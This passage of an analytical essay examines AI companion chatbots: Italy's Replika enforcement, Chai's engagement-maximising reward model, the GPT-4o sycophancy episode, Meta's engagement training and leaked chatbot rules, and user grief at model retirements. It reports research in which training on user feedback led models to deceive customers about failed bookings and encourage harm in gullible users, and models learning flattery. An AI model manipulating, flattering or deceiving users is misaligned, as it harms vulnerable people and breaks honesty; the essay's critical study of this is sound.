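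The authority ordered Luka to correct the age checks and the remaining faults in the privacy policy within 30 days, and to report on its measures within 60. The policy was still only in English, lacked precise storage periods and could mislead people about data transfers.

These tests show why a regulator should not simply accept a provider's letter, but they could check only what users can see. Inspectors could enter a false birthday as a child could, but when they flagged a conversation as inappropriate, they could not determine what Luka did with the report. Similar tests could not have verified de-identification in Model Development, because the chat screen does not show whether a snippet still contains a name. The decision describes the de-identification process based on Luka's own letter and mentions no inspection of actual snippets. An independent audit would have needed samples of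 the cleaned text and access to the original conversations to see how many samples could be matched to them.

### The amount of the fine

The Garante announced a €5 million fine on 19 May 2025 (*AI*, 2025). It has removed the amount and the calculation from the published decision, marking the gaps "omissis", so outsiders cannot check how much weight it gave to the risks for children, Luka's cooperation or the company's revenue. Publishing the fine is itself an additional penalty, which does not apply while an appeal is pending.

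The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Luka was probably smaller than that, in which case it received a quarter of the maximum. Enforcement Tracker (2025), a database of data protection penalties, ranks the fine 16th among 543 in Italy and notes that Luka could have halved it by paying within sixty days. Luka appealed instead.

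### The Dutch establishment and the annulled OpenAI fine

Luka had also argued that the Garante was the wrong authority. Under the regulation's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only European establishment in one member state deals mostly with that state's regulator, which leads any case in cooperation with the others. A company with no European establishment can face the regulator of every country where it offers its service. Luka said that its only establishment was in the Netherlands, where employees took part in decisions about personal data and the language model, including those that affected Italian users. If so, the Dutch authority should have led the case.

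The Garante rejected Luka's claim to have an establishment in the Netherlands for lack of evidence. Luka had not named a Dutch company or supplied any registration document, and neither its privacy policies nor its terms of service mentioned the Netherlands. The terms described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. According to the Garante's summary, Luka also argued in the same letter of May 2023 that no data transfer took place because the rule on European establishments did not apply, which is hard to reconcile with having one.

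Luka's claim was legally arguable, because an establishment need not be a separate company, and a stable office whose staff carry on real activity can be enough. But Luka would have had to show who worked at such an office and what they decided. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, lists the result as a "national case" in its summary, *AI* (2025).

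On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, annulled a larger Italian fine over the same question. The Garante had imposed that €15 million penalty on OpenAI in November 2024, on charges that closely resembled those against Luka. It alleged that OpenAI had not proved that it had identified a legal basis before training the models behind ChatGPT, had not informed people properly and had not checked users' ages. It also accused OpenAI of not reporting a data breach and not running a public information campaign.

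The court's reasoning depended on a few dates. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023. The Garante opened its sanction proceedings on 26 January 2024, and the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February. The Garante then sent the Irish regulator the files on breaches it considered to be continuing, but kept those on breaches it considered complete before that date. It argued that the authority with jurisdiction when a breach occurred should handle it.

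The court disagreed. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company acquires a European establishment before the final decision. The Board had described such changes as "mainly" affecting continuing breaches, so the judge concluded that completed breaches were not excluded. She added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to examine the breach before deciding who had the power to examine it. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

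The court therefore ruled only on competence. It did not need to consider OpenAI's other objections, including those about the legal basis for training, and it did not find that OpenAI had complied with the law.

The judgment helps Luka only if its Dutch establishment existed. OpenAI had a named subsidiary and a letter from the Irish regulator, whereas Luka had described some employees in general terms. If Luka can now produce evidence of the establishment, the fine may not stand, even though the Garante judged the facts as of 2 February 2023. Under the Rome court's reasoning, the company needs to have had a main or sole European establishment before the final decision of 10 April 2025.

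One passage in the judgment might help Luka even without a Dutch office. The court cited two Italian Supreme Court rulings that made the Garante's power to impose penalties depend on a company or stable organisation in Italy, and noted that OpenAI had neither. Read broadly, this would protect any foreign provider that serves Italians from abroad, but the court probably did not mean that, because it also accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the case against OpenAI before Ireland took over. The regulation itself covers companies outside the Union that offer services to people in it.

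Even if a challenge to the Italian authority's competence succeeded, the Dutch authority could take up the case. The original block is a separate question from the fine, because a national regulator may adopt provisional measures when people urgently need protection, even if another authority leads. However, the regulation limits these measures to three months, and the Italian restriction lasted more than four.

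### The appeal and the inquiry into training

In May 2026 the Garante still listed Luka's appeal as pending. The OpenAI judgment does not bind the court hearing the appeal, and the fine stands unless that court annuls or reduces it.

The separate inquiry into training matters more to people who confide in Replika. When the authority announced it in May 2025, it asked Luka about the system's whole life cycle: which categories of data it used, how it assessed risks and protected the data during development and training, and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised them. The answers could establish whether snippets like the vet's were personal data and, if so, whether legitimate interest was a sufficient legal basis for using them. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) lists "relational" AI among the authority's most significant areas of work. However, the authority's page on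 the Replika case linked to no later decision in May 2026, and it appears not to have ruled on the training more than three years after the urgent order.

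## Chai: training a chatbot to prolong conversations

The Italian decision lists the reactions and snippets that Luka collected from Replika users, but doesn't explain how Luka used them to improve the chatbot's replies. Chai Research, whose app lets people create and chat with AI characters, published its method for doing this in March 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a second model on the behaviour of Chai's users and used it to pick the replies most likely to keep people talking.

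The system that Irvine and colleagues describe is no longer current. Its chatbot ran on GPT-J 6B, a freely available language model with six billion parameters, whereas by December 2025 Chai was deploying models with 235 billion. Their aim of optimising for engagement and entertainment, which they considered critical in a social chatbot, has outlasted that system. They used private conversations to pursue it.

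### From a user's behaviour to the next reply

Irvine and colleagues thought that training a reward model on paid annotators' judgements would be slow and expensive, and that annotators would struggle to tell how engaging a reply was. They instead took their labels from what users did in the app.

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. A program then labelled each chatbot reply 1 (engaging) or 0 (not engaging). The simplest rule gave a 0 to the last few replies before the user left and a 1 to all earlier ones. Giving a 0 to only the last two worked best. Another rule gave a 0 to any reply the user had asked the app to regenerate. The researchers also tried star ratings, but 84% of these were the maximum of four stars, and a model that predicted four-star ratings barely lengthened conversations.

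The third step was to train the reward model, a small language model from the GPT-2 family, to predict the label:

*R*(*r*) = P(*y* = 1 | *r*, *c*)

Here *r* is a possible reply, *c* is the conversation so far and *y* is the label. If the label records whether the user kept writing, a score of 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance that she will. When a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the server sent the one with the highest score:

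reply sent = argmax *R*(*r*), for *r* in {*r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃, *r*₄}

Suppose Mina writes again that she can't face work tomorrow. The candidates and their scores are invented.

| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting. Get some sleep, and ring your sister before work." | 0.52 |
| "I'm sorry, that's rough." | 0.61 |
| "What is it about tomorrow that you dread most?" | 0.78 |
| "Don't go to bed yet. There's something I've never told you." | 0.84 |

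The server sends the last one. The third reply is what a good friend might ask, and the method would often choose replies like it, so it can make a chatbot better company. The first scores lowest because people who take its advice to sleep stop typing, so replies like it often come at the end of a conversation and receive a 0. The label is the same whether the user left because she was bored, felt better or had reached her bus stop. The rule would also favour the manipulative farewells that researchers later found in companion apps.

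The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply. Chai released these to the public and described them as anonymised. A conversation without names can still identify someone through details such as their job and where they live. A company also cannot recall a public dataset once others have copied it.

### What the tests measured

Chai tested the reward model by randomly assigning live users to a chatbot with or without it. Most tests of conversation length lasted about twelve hours, while tests of retention followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. Chai called retention its "north star metric" and counted users as retained if they sent at least one message on day 30. As a substitute, it used mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session, which it could measure within hours.

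According to the paper's summary, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Both are relative changes, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase means 130. In the detailed results, the largest gain from the reward model alone is 51%. In another test, raising the number of candidates from four to sixteen added nearly 14%. Multiplying the two gains gives an increase of about 71%, which may be the source of the 70% figure. Chai kept to four candidates because using more cost more and made users wait.

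A thirty-day comparison of three reward models is more informative than either headline:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 percentage points, so the second and third models may have been equally good at bringing people back. But the model that lengthened conversations most had the lowest retention of the three, so the summary's claim that longer conversations "translate" into retention is too simple. Avoiding replies that people disliked hardly lengthened their conversations but apparently gave them more reason to return.

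Neither measure records how people were doing afterwards. Mina might sleep less, spend more than she can afford or stop ringing her sister, and both figures could still go up. Average conversation length rises whether many people write slightly more or a few write all night. Retention might also fall when the chatbot helps someone, for example if a shy person makes friends with its help and stops using it. Since Chai compared one version of its chatbot with another, its tests could not show whether people were better off with the app than without it.

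If success is measured by engagement, a conversation about self-harm also counts as a success when it continues. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, covers Chai's practices from July to September 2025. Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Instead, it switched flagged messages to a model trained to reply that the text was inappropriate. It also did not check the output of all its models for harmful material. Chai told the regulator that it had since begun to redirect messages linked to certain harms. Engagement figures would not have shown these gaps, and a provider that judged its chatbot by those figures alone would have had little reason to close them.

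### XiaoIce and the case for engagement

Microsoft designed a companion around such a measure before Chai did. It launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, and *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 660 million users. Microsoft optimised XiaoIce for the expected number of conversation turns per session, which averaged 23. To choose its character, Microsoft analysed the conversations of millions of people, set aside users who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests, and found that most of the remaining "desired" users were young women. It therefore made XiaoIce in China an 18-year-old girl who was "reliable, sympathetic, affectionate" and funny.

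Zhou and colleagues foresaw that a chatbot could inflate its score with tricks. Asking a vague question like "what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but people tire of a companion that keeps doing it. Booking a ticket quickly shortens the conversation but gives the user a reason to trust the chatbot next time. Microsoft therefore averaged turns over one to six months, so that a trick that drove people away would lower the figure. In one sample conversation in the paper, XiaoIce wishes the user good night and lets him go.

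Critics sometimes underrate the companies' case for training chatbots to prolong conversations. Using a companion app is voluntary, and users know more about what they enjoy than paid raters do. Novels and television series also hold people's attention for hours. Many people use Chai to write interactive fiction, and for them a return visit is decent evidence that they liked the story. The results for the three reward models give this some support, since Chai kept more users by showing them fewer replies they disliked.

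The argument is weaker for someone who relies on a companion for comfort, because the product can itself create the wish to return. Some regular casino customers, for example, wish they could stop. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier account of the Microsoft chatbot, says long sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives". The longest Chinese session it reports ran to 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, or about one turn every 15 seconds. The user may well have valued the conversation, but its length is also a reason for concern.

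Engagement is therefore reasonable evidence that users enjoy a chatbot, but poor evidence that it benefits them. Providers could collect better evidence fairly easily. Chai had already randomly split thousands of users into two groups and followed them for a month, so it could have asked both groups at the end how they were sleeping, whether they felt lonely and whether they were glad they had spent time with the chatbot.

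### What Chai has published since

Irvine and colleagues planned a "data fly-wheel" that would retrain the language model and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data lengthened conversations by about another 11 percentage points, more than twice the gain from a tenfold larger reward model. Such gains give a company a commercial reason to keep as many conversations as it can, whatever its users would prefer.

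According to its own timeline, Chai used reinforcement learning in May 2023 to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". This method changes the language model itself so that it earns higher scores. Chai trained its next reward model on 100 million user signals. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) combined three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters into one chatbot and again judged the result by engagement and 30-day retention. Chai reports that newer training methods raised engagement by a further 20% in March 2024 and 15% in March 2025. In November 2025 the company began work on much larger models "with the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime", and a month later it reported that both had risen by 25%.

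Chai states on its *Applied Research* page that only making the AI better raises "monetization and engagement", which comes close to defining "better" by those two figures. In PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a press release from July, founder William Beauchamp also promises to protect customers' "long-term wellbeing", and the company describes more safety testing and human oversight. The release reports annual revenue above $100 million and calls Chai "the most engaging social AI", but it includes no measurement of wellbeing.

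Other companion providers track similar figures. Company documents reportedly show that people spend an average of more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and its Chinese counterpart (IANS, *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns*, 2026). Apple removed Talkie from its App Store in November after journalists gathered parents' accounts of its chatbots having sexual and abusive conversations with their children.

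### Training on the approval of simulated users

In 2023 the reward model could only choose among four replies that the chatbot would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning removes that limit, because over many rounds a model can learn replies it would almost never have produced at the start. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training could lead a model to manipulate or deceive users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They cite Chai's paper as an example of optimizing a chatbot for user feedback.

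The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models simulated the users, in conversations only one or two exchanges long, and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

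There were four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. In the second, a booking tool failed, but users could not see that it had. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and were more inclined to rate the chatbot well if they went ahead. In the fourth, users asked political questions and liked answers that matched their own views.

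The chatbot learned to exploit all four within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, theft and violence in the therapy setting, and told customers that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

These first results are less surprising than they sound, because the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward harm. They then made some, but not all, of the therapy users "gameable", using background notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. Williams and colleagues say the result did not depend on telling the model outright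 that a user was gullible.

Companion chatbots often have access to such cues. Mina's memory summary included "Has few friends", and a model trained on ratings could learn to treat users with that note differently, even if no one at the company intended it. Testers would struggle to notice this. If 2% of users received the harmful replies, a tester who tried twenty randomly chosen user profiles would have about a two-in-three chance of selecting none of the affected users.

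Two remedies worked only in part. Adding standard safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original.

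The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit vulnerable users, if such users exist and reward the wrong replies. It cannot show how many real users reward them. The researchers judged a trial with real people too costly and ethically difficult, although they point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators. The researchers also tried longer conversations, of up to ten steps, but these were too unstable to be informative. They trained on ratings, whereas Chai's main signal was whether people kept writing. Training on these two signals may not produce the same behaviour, because someone may keep writing to a chatbot to argue with it.

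### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a much milder version of the problem reached the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

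Part of the cause was a reward signal that the update added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had found the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of the ratings alone, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

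OpenAI's checks before release missed the update's sycophancy, and Chai's measures would have missed it too. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

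OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, including deception and problems with personality, as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI itself would still decide whether a model had passed.

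OpenAI also planned to change what it rewarded. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Microsoft had earlier answered the problem of easy tricks the same way. Rewarding long-term satisfaction should catch flattery that users eventually find tiresome, but it may miss flattery that they grow attached to. Some users were attached enough to GPT-4o to protest when OpenAI retired it.

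### Meta's tests with real users

Meta has since built something similar to the flywheel that Chai planned. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their declared goal was engagement, which they measured by breadth (the number of days people used the characters) and depth (how much people used them, if they used them at all). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

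Meta's main reward signal came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also built models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but concluded that they were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the model learned to rate flattery highly. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

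Under Chai's rule, the same good night would have counted against the chatbot because the user then left. Two signals from the same people can therefore favour opposite behaviour in a companion chatbot, and the provider decides which one to follow. Meta predicted whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but decided to use these predictions only to help choose examples for fine-tuning.

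The twelfth version shows a limit of this kind of training. On conversations from users, Meta's reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored higher but engaged users less. Meta afterwards treated any rate above 65% as a warning.

These findings support Williams and colleagues in that real users' feedback rewarded flattery, but they qualify the argument because a careful provider noticed this and stopped. However, Meta's safeguard responds to lost engagement, so it would have caught the twelfth version's excesses but might have missed a therapy chatbot that told people what they wanted to hear. Average gains across all users would also hide harm to 2% of them. Meta counted a rise in replies with positive sentiment, from about 45% to 60%,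 as an improvement. Many users may have welcomed the change, but a more flattering chatbot would produce the same figure.

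## Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o: when the provider changes a companion

Chai and Meta changed their chatbots in small steps and measured how much people used them. A provider can also make a change so large that users say their companion has died. Luka did this in February 2023, when it stopped Replika from engaging in erotic role-play. OpenAI did it in August 2025 and again in February 2026, when it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Both companies still held the users' conversations, but users were now talking to a different system.

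### The end of erotic role-play on Replika

Until early February 2023, Replika's subscribers could flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions, and roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with theirs. Then Replika began to answer such messages with "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developer, Luka, removed erotic role-play worldwide without alerting users. People did not know why it was gone or whether it would return, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Users of free accounts, which had never included the feature, also complained that their companions' personalities had changed.

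On 24 March, Luka offered earlier users the option to restore their original companions, including erotic role-play. Its chief executive had concluded that the company must "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Outsiders could not check whether the restored companions matched the originals. Luka may have adjusted its filters several times after the first change, and users had only old transcripts for comparison.

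The Italian authority, the Garante, announced its urgent order on 3 February. De Freitas and colleagues treat that as the date of the change and describe the removal as a response to the order. Luka's letters to the Garante support a narrower link. On 31 March, the company listed the steps it had taken with specific reference to the order, and one was to limit sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February 2023. Luka had already restored the feature for earlier users by then, so the restriction it reported was also the arrangement that gave them access again. The Garante's summary of the letter gives no reason for the earlier worldwide removal, and the order covered only people in Italy.

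In June, Luka promised that Replika would not have sexual conversations with users in Italy once the service reopened. They could choose between a free version and a paid one with romantic content, and card payment would serve as a further age check. The kind of partner Replika could be now depended on where users lived and when they had joined.

### Grief in Reddit posts and in experiments

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to "identity discontinuity", a user's perception that the companion's persona is no longer consistent and the original companion has gone, even if the name and stored conversations are the same. Earlier psychological research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memory. By that standard, a Replika that remembered everything about a user but rejected his advances could seem like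 somebody else.

Two surveys suggested how much users had to lose. In one, 101 Replika users on Reddit rated Replika higher than a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction. Only close family scored higher. In the other, 120 users recruited with the help of Replika's chief executive rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both samples came from enthusiast communities, so casual users may feel much less.

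To study the change, the researchers collected 12,793 posts made in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of posts containing expressions from a mental health dictionary, such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone", rose from 0.13% (4 of 3,072) to 0.65% (63 of 9,721). The share mentioning refunds rose more, from 0.10% to 3.30%.

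The share of posts about mental health grew fivefold, but their daily number grew about twentyfold because people were also posting four times as much. The researchers found no similar rise in negativity in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so seasonal patterns or a general dislike of updates are unlikely to explain it. However, news of the Italian order came at the same time and may also have upset people. The researchers also read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, and found that 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles and 32 linked them to changes in Replika. The posts are good evidence that the change distressed some committed users, but they don't establish what proportion of all users it harmed.

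De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with a proper comparison group, though the update was imaginary. They analysed answers from 320 users of various companion apps. Some had read that their companion would think and act as before, and others that it had lost interest in deep interactions, rejected their attempts to hang out and was cold towards them. Some users in each group were also told that they could return to the original companion. The table gives the average mourning they expected to feel, on a 100-point scale.

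| Imagined update | No option to revert | Option to revert |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to revert reduced mourning for the cold companion by about a quarter, but mourning remained well above the level for an unchanged companion. The option slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people wonder what the company had done. People who perceived a greater loss of identity also expected to mourn more, which fits the proposed explanation.

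Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment can show cause and effect, but only for the feelings they predicted after reading a short scenario. Most participants regarded their companion as a friend and did not subscribe. The researchers measured mourning, perceived identity and how far the update devalued the product, so their claim to have causal evidence of worse mental health goes beyond what the experiment shows.

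Improvements can cause grief too. In another experiment with 302 users, expected mourning rose from 14 to 21 when the companion only became better at understanding language, and to 40 when its new abilities also let it love hundreds of other people at once.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, presenting it as an improvement, and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that protests spread within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o and that OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI's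 chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). People who wanted GPT-4o for company were therefore likely to be switched to another model in the conversations that mattered most to them.

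On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the improvements users had asked for, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring older models would let it focus on the ones most people used. OpenAI did not cite safety in the announcement, although Wu notes that in August 2025 it had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

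The figure of 0.1% is hard to interpret. OpenAI did not say whether it included people on free accounts, who had not regained access to GPT-4o. It also amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. A daily count does not measure how much those people relied on the model.

Other customers had more time to prepare, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and the developer schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

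| Who used GPT-4o | End of access | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT subscribers | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Business and education customers, in custom chatbots | 3 April 2026 | 64 days |
| Developers using the version closest to ChatGPT's | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| Developers using older, dated versions | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

Subscribers could still open their old conversations, but any new replies would come from newer models. As of December 2026, people with technical skill can still use dated versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but the latest is from November 2024 and lacks changes that ChatGPT users came to know in 2025. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave only three months' notice for these versions.

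Switching to a newer model gave users only brief stability. OpenAI had said GPT-5.1 was among the models it improved in response to GPT-4o's users, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o. OpenAI later gave subscribers 30 days before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days before retiring o3, according to its *Model release notes*.

### What the protesters wanted

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published under the hashtag in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship". People who believe that their companion exists only in one company's model cannot take it to a competitor, so they put pressure on the company instead. Claims about users' rights appeared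 in 52% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice, but the first group contained only 31 posts.

Wu followed the movement until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. In 46% of the posts with a specific demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% they wanted it to restore or maintain access. They objected to changes in the model's behaviour, including the switching of sensitive conversations, in about 21%, and asked for compensation or similar redress in only 1%.

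These percentages are approximate because Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify the posts and has not finished checking the results against human judgement. People who adapted to the new models had little reason to post, so neither study shows how most GPT-4o users reacted.

### Urgent corrections and ordinary retirements

No provider could reasonably promise never to change a companion. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, then reversed it within days. If OpenAI had needed each user's consent to do so, those who enjoyed the flattery could have kept the update. Running an old model also takes computing power and staff to keep testing it for newly discovered faults.

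The users' enthusiasm is ambiguous evidence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. This is plausible, given what Chai and Meta learned about training on users' reactions. But a provider could use the same argument to dismiss almost any complaint, blaming users for an attachment that its own training encouraged.

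The case for acting without notice depends on how urgent the danger is. OpenAI presented GPT-4o's retirement as an ordinary product decision and gave developers three months to prepare, so it could probably have given subscribers the same. Luka's position in 2023 was more difficult because protecting children justified quick action. The company had failed to set up working age checks, so it could not reliably have removed erotic role-play for minors alone, which is partly why adults lost it too. Even so, Luka could have told adults what it was doing and whether it expected the change to last.

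### What the remedies would leave in place

Suppose Mina has spent a year talking to a chatbot that plays a gruff sea captain, and the provider plans to replace the model behind him. **Notice** would let her save conversations and say goodbye, a chance one GPT-4o user in Lai's study regretted not having. The provider alone would still decide whether to replace the model.

The notice should state whether the change is permanent. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed about 800 posts, mostly from five Reddit communities, and found that people who thought a change was reversible often tried repeatedly to repair their companion. One kept loading old conversations into a chatbot despite expecting the companion to "glitch, and die again". The researchers contrast these users with others who accepted a permanent loss, but their table also lists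 repair attempts for permanent losses, so the difference may be smaller than they suggest.

A **transition period**, with both models available, works well for people who need to test their instructions on a replacement, but it may do less for people who are attached to the old model. After GPT-4o's return, subscribers had about six months with both models, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose using such a period for a deliberate ending, in which the chatbot reviews what the user has learned and encourages contact with other people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also treats the lack of natural endings as a harm, and gives the example of Tamagotchi virtual pets that grow up, find a partner and leave. Mina might find such a farewell comforting, or she might resent a company for scripting it.

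Requiring Mina's **consent to personality changes** would give her more power, including the right to keep the captain as he is. The provider would then have to keep running the old model, and she could refuse a correction she needed. Her companion might also influence her choice. One user in the Reddit study decided to transfer a chatbot's personality "in agreement with this chatbot".

A provider could ask users to consent to changes in a companion's personality and only notify them of safety corrections. But the provider would decide how to classify each change, and the removal of erotic role-play from Replika was arguably both. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) proposes "relational impact assessments" for companion systems. If a provider had to complete one before a major change, outsiders could at least examine the provider's reasons afterwards.

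With **export**, Mina could take her conversations, the notes about her and the captain's instructions to another service. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes Reddit users who rebuilt their companions using custom versions of ChatGPT, and another who grieved because theirs were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". The same instructions can produce a different captain because much of a character's manner comes from the model's training, which Mina cannot export. If people judge identity mainly by personality, export preserves the less important part of the captain. Exporting also gives a second company a copy of her private conversations, and the first company keeps its copy unless she has it deleted.

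A **locally run model** would give Mina the most control. If she ran the captain on her own computer, no provider could read their conversations, change his character or shut him down. She would need suitable hardware and some skill, and nobody could run GPT-4o this way unless OpenAI published its parameters. In about 4% of the posts that made a demand in Wu's study, users asked for long-term preservation or independent use, including local use. But no provider could correct a local captain if he encouraged Mina to harm herself, and he would still be available to her at any hour.

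## Meta's internal chatbot rules and its use of conversations for advertising

Meta controls how its chatbots behave on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and keeps the record of users' conversations with them, whereas someone running a companion on their own computer would control both themselves. The company writes the chatbots' rules and supplies the assistant Meta AI and a range of characters. It makes most of its money from advertising, which since December 2025 has drawn on what people tell the chatbots. Meta announced the advertising policy itself, but its rules for chatbot behaviour became public only because Reuters obtained a copy.

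### What the standards allowed

In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

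The standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child and comment on the child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also prohibited hate speech, but made an exception for statements that demeaned people for characteristics such as race.

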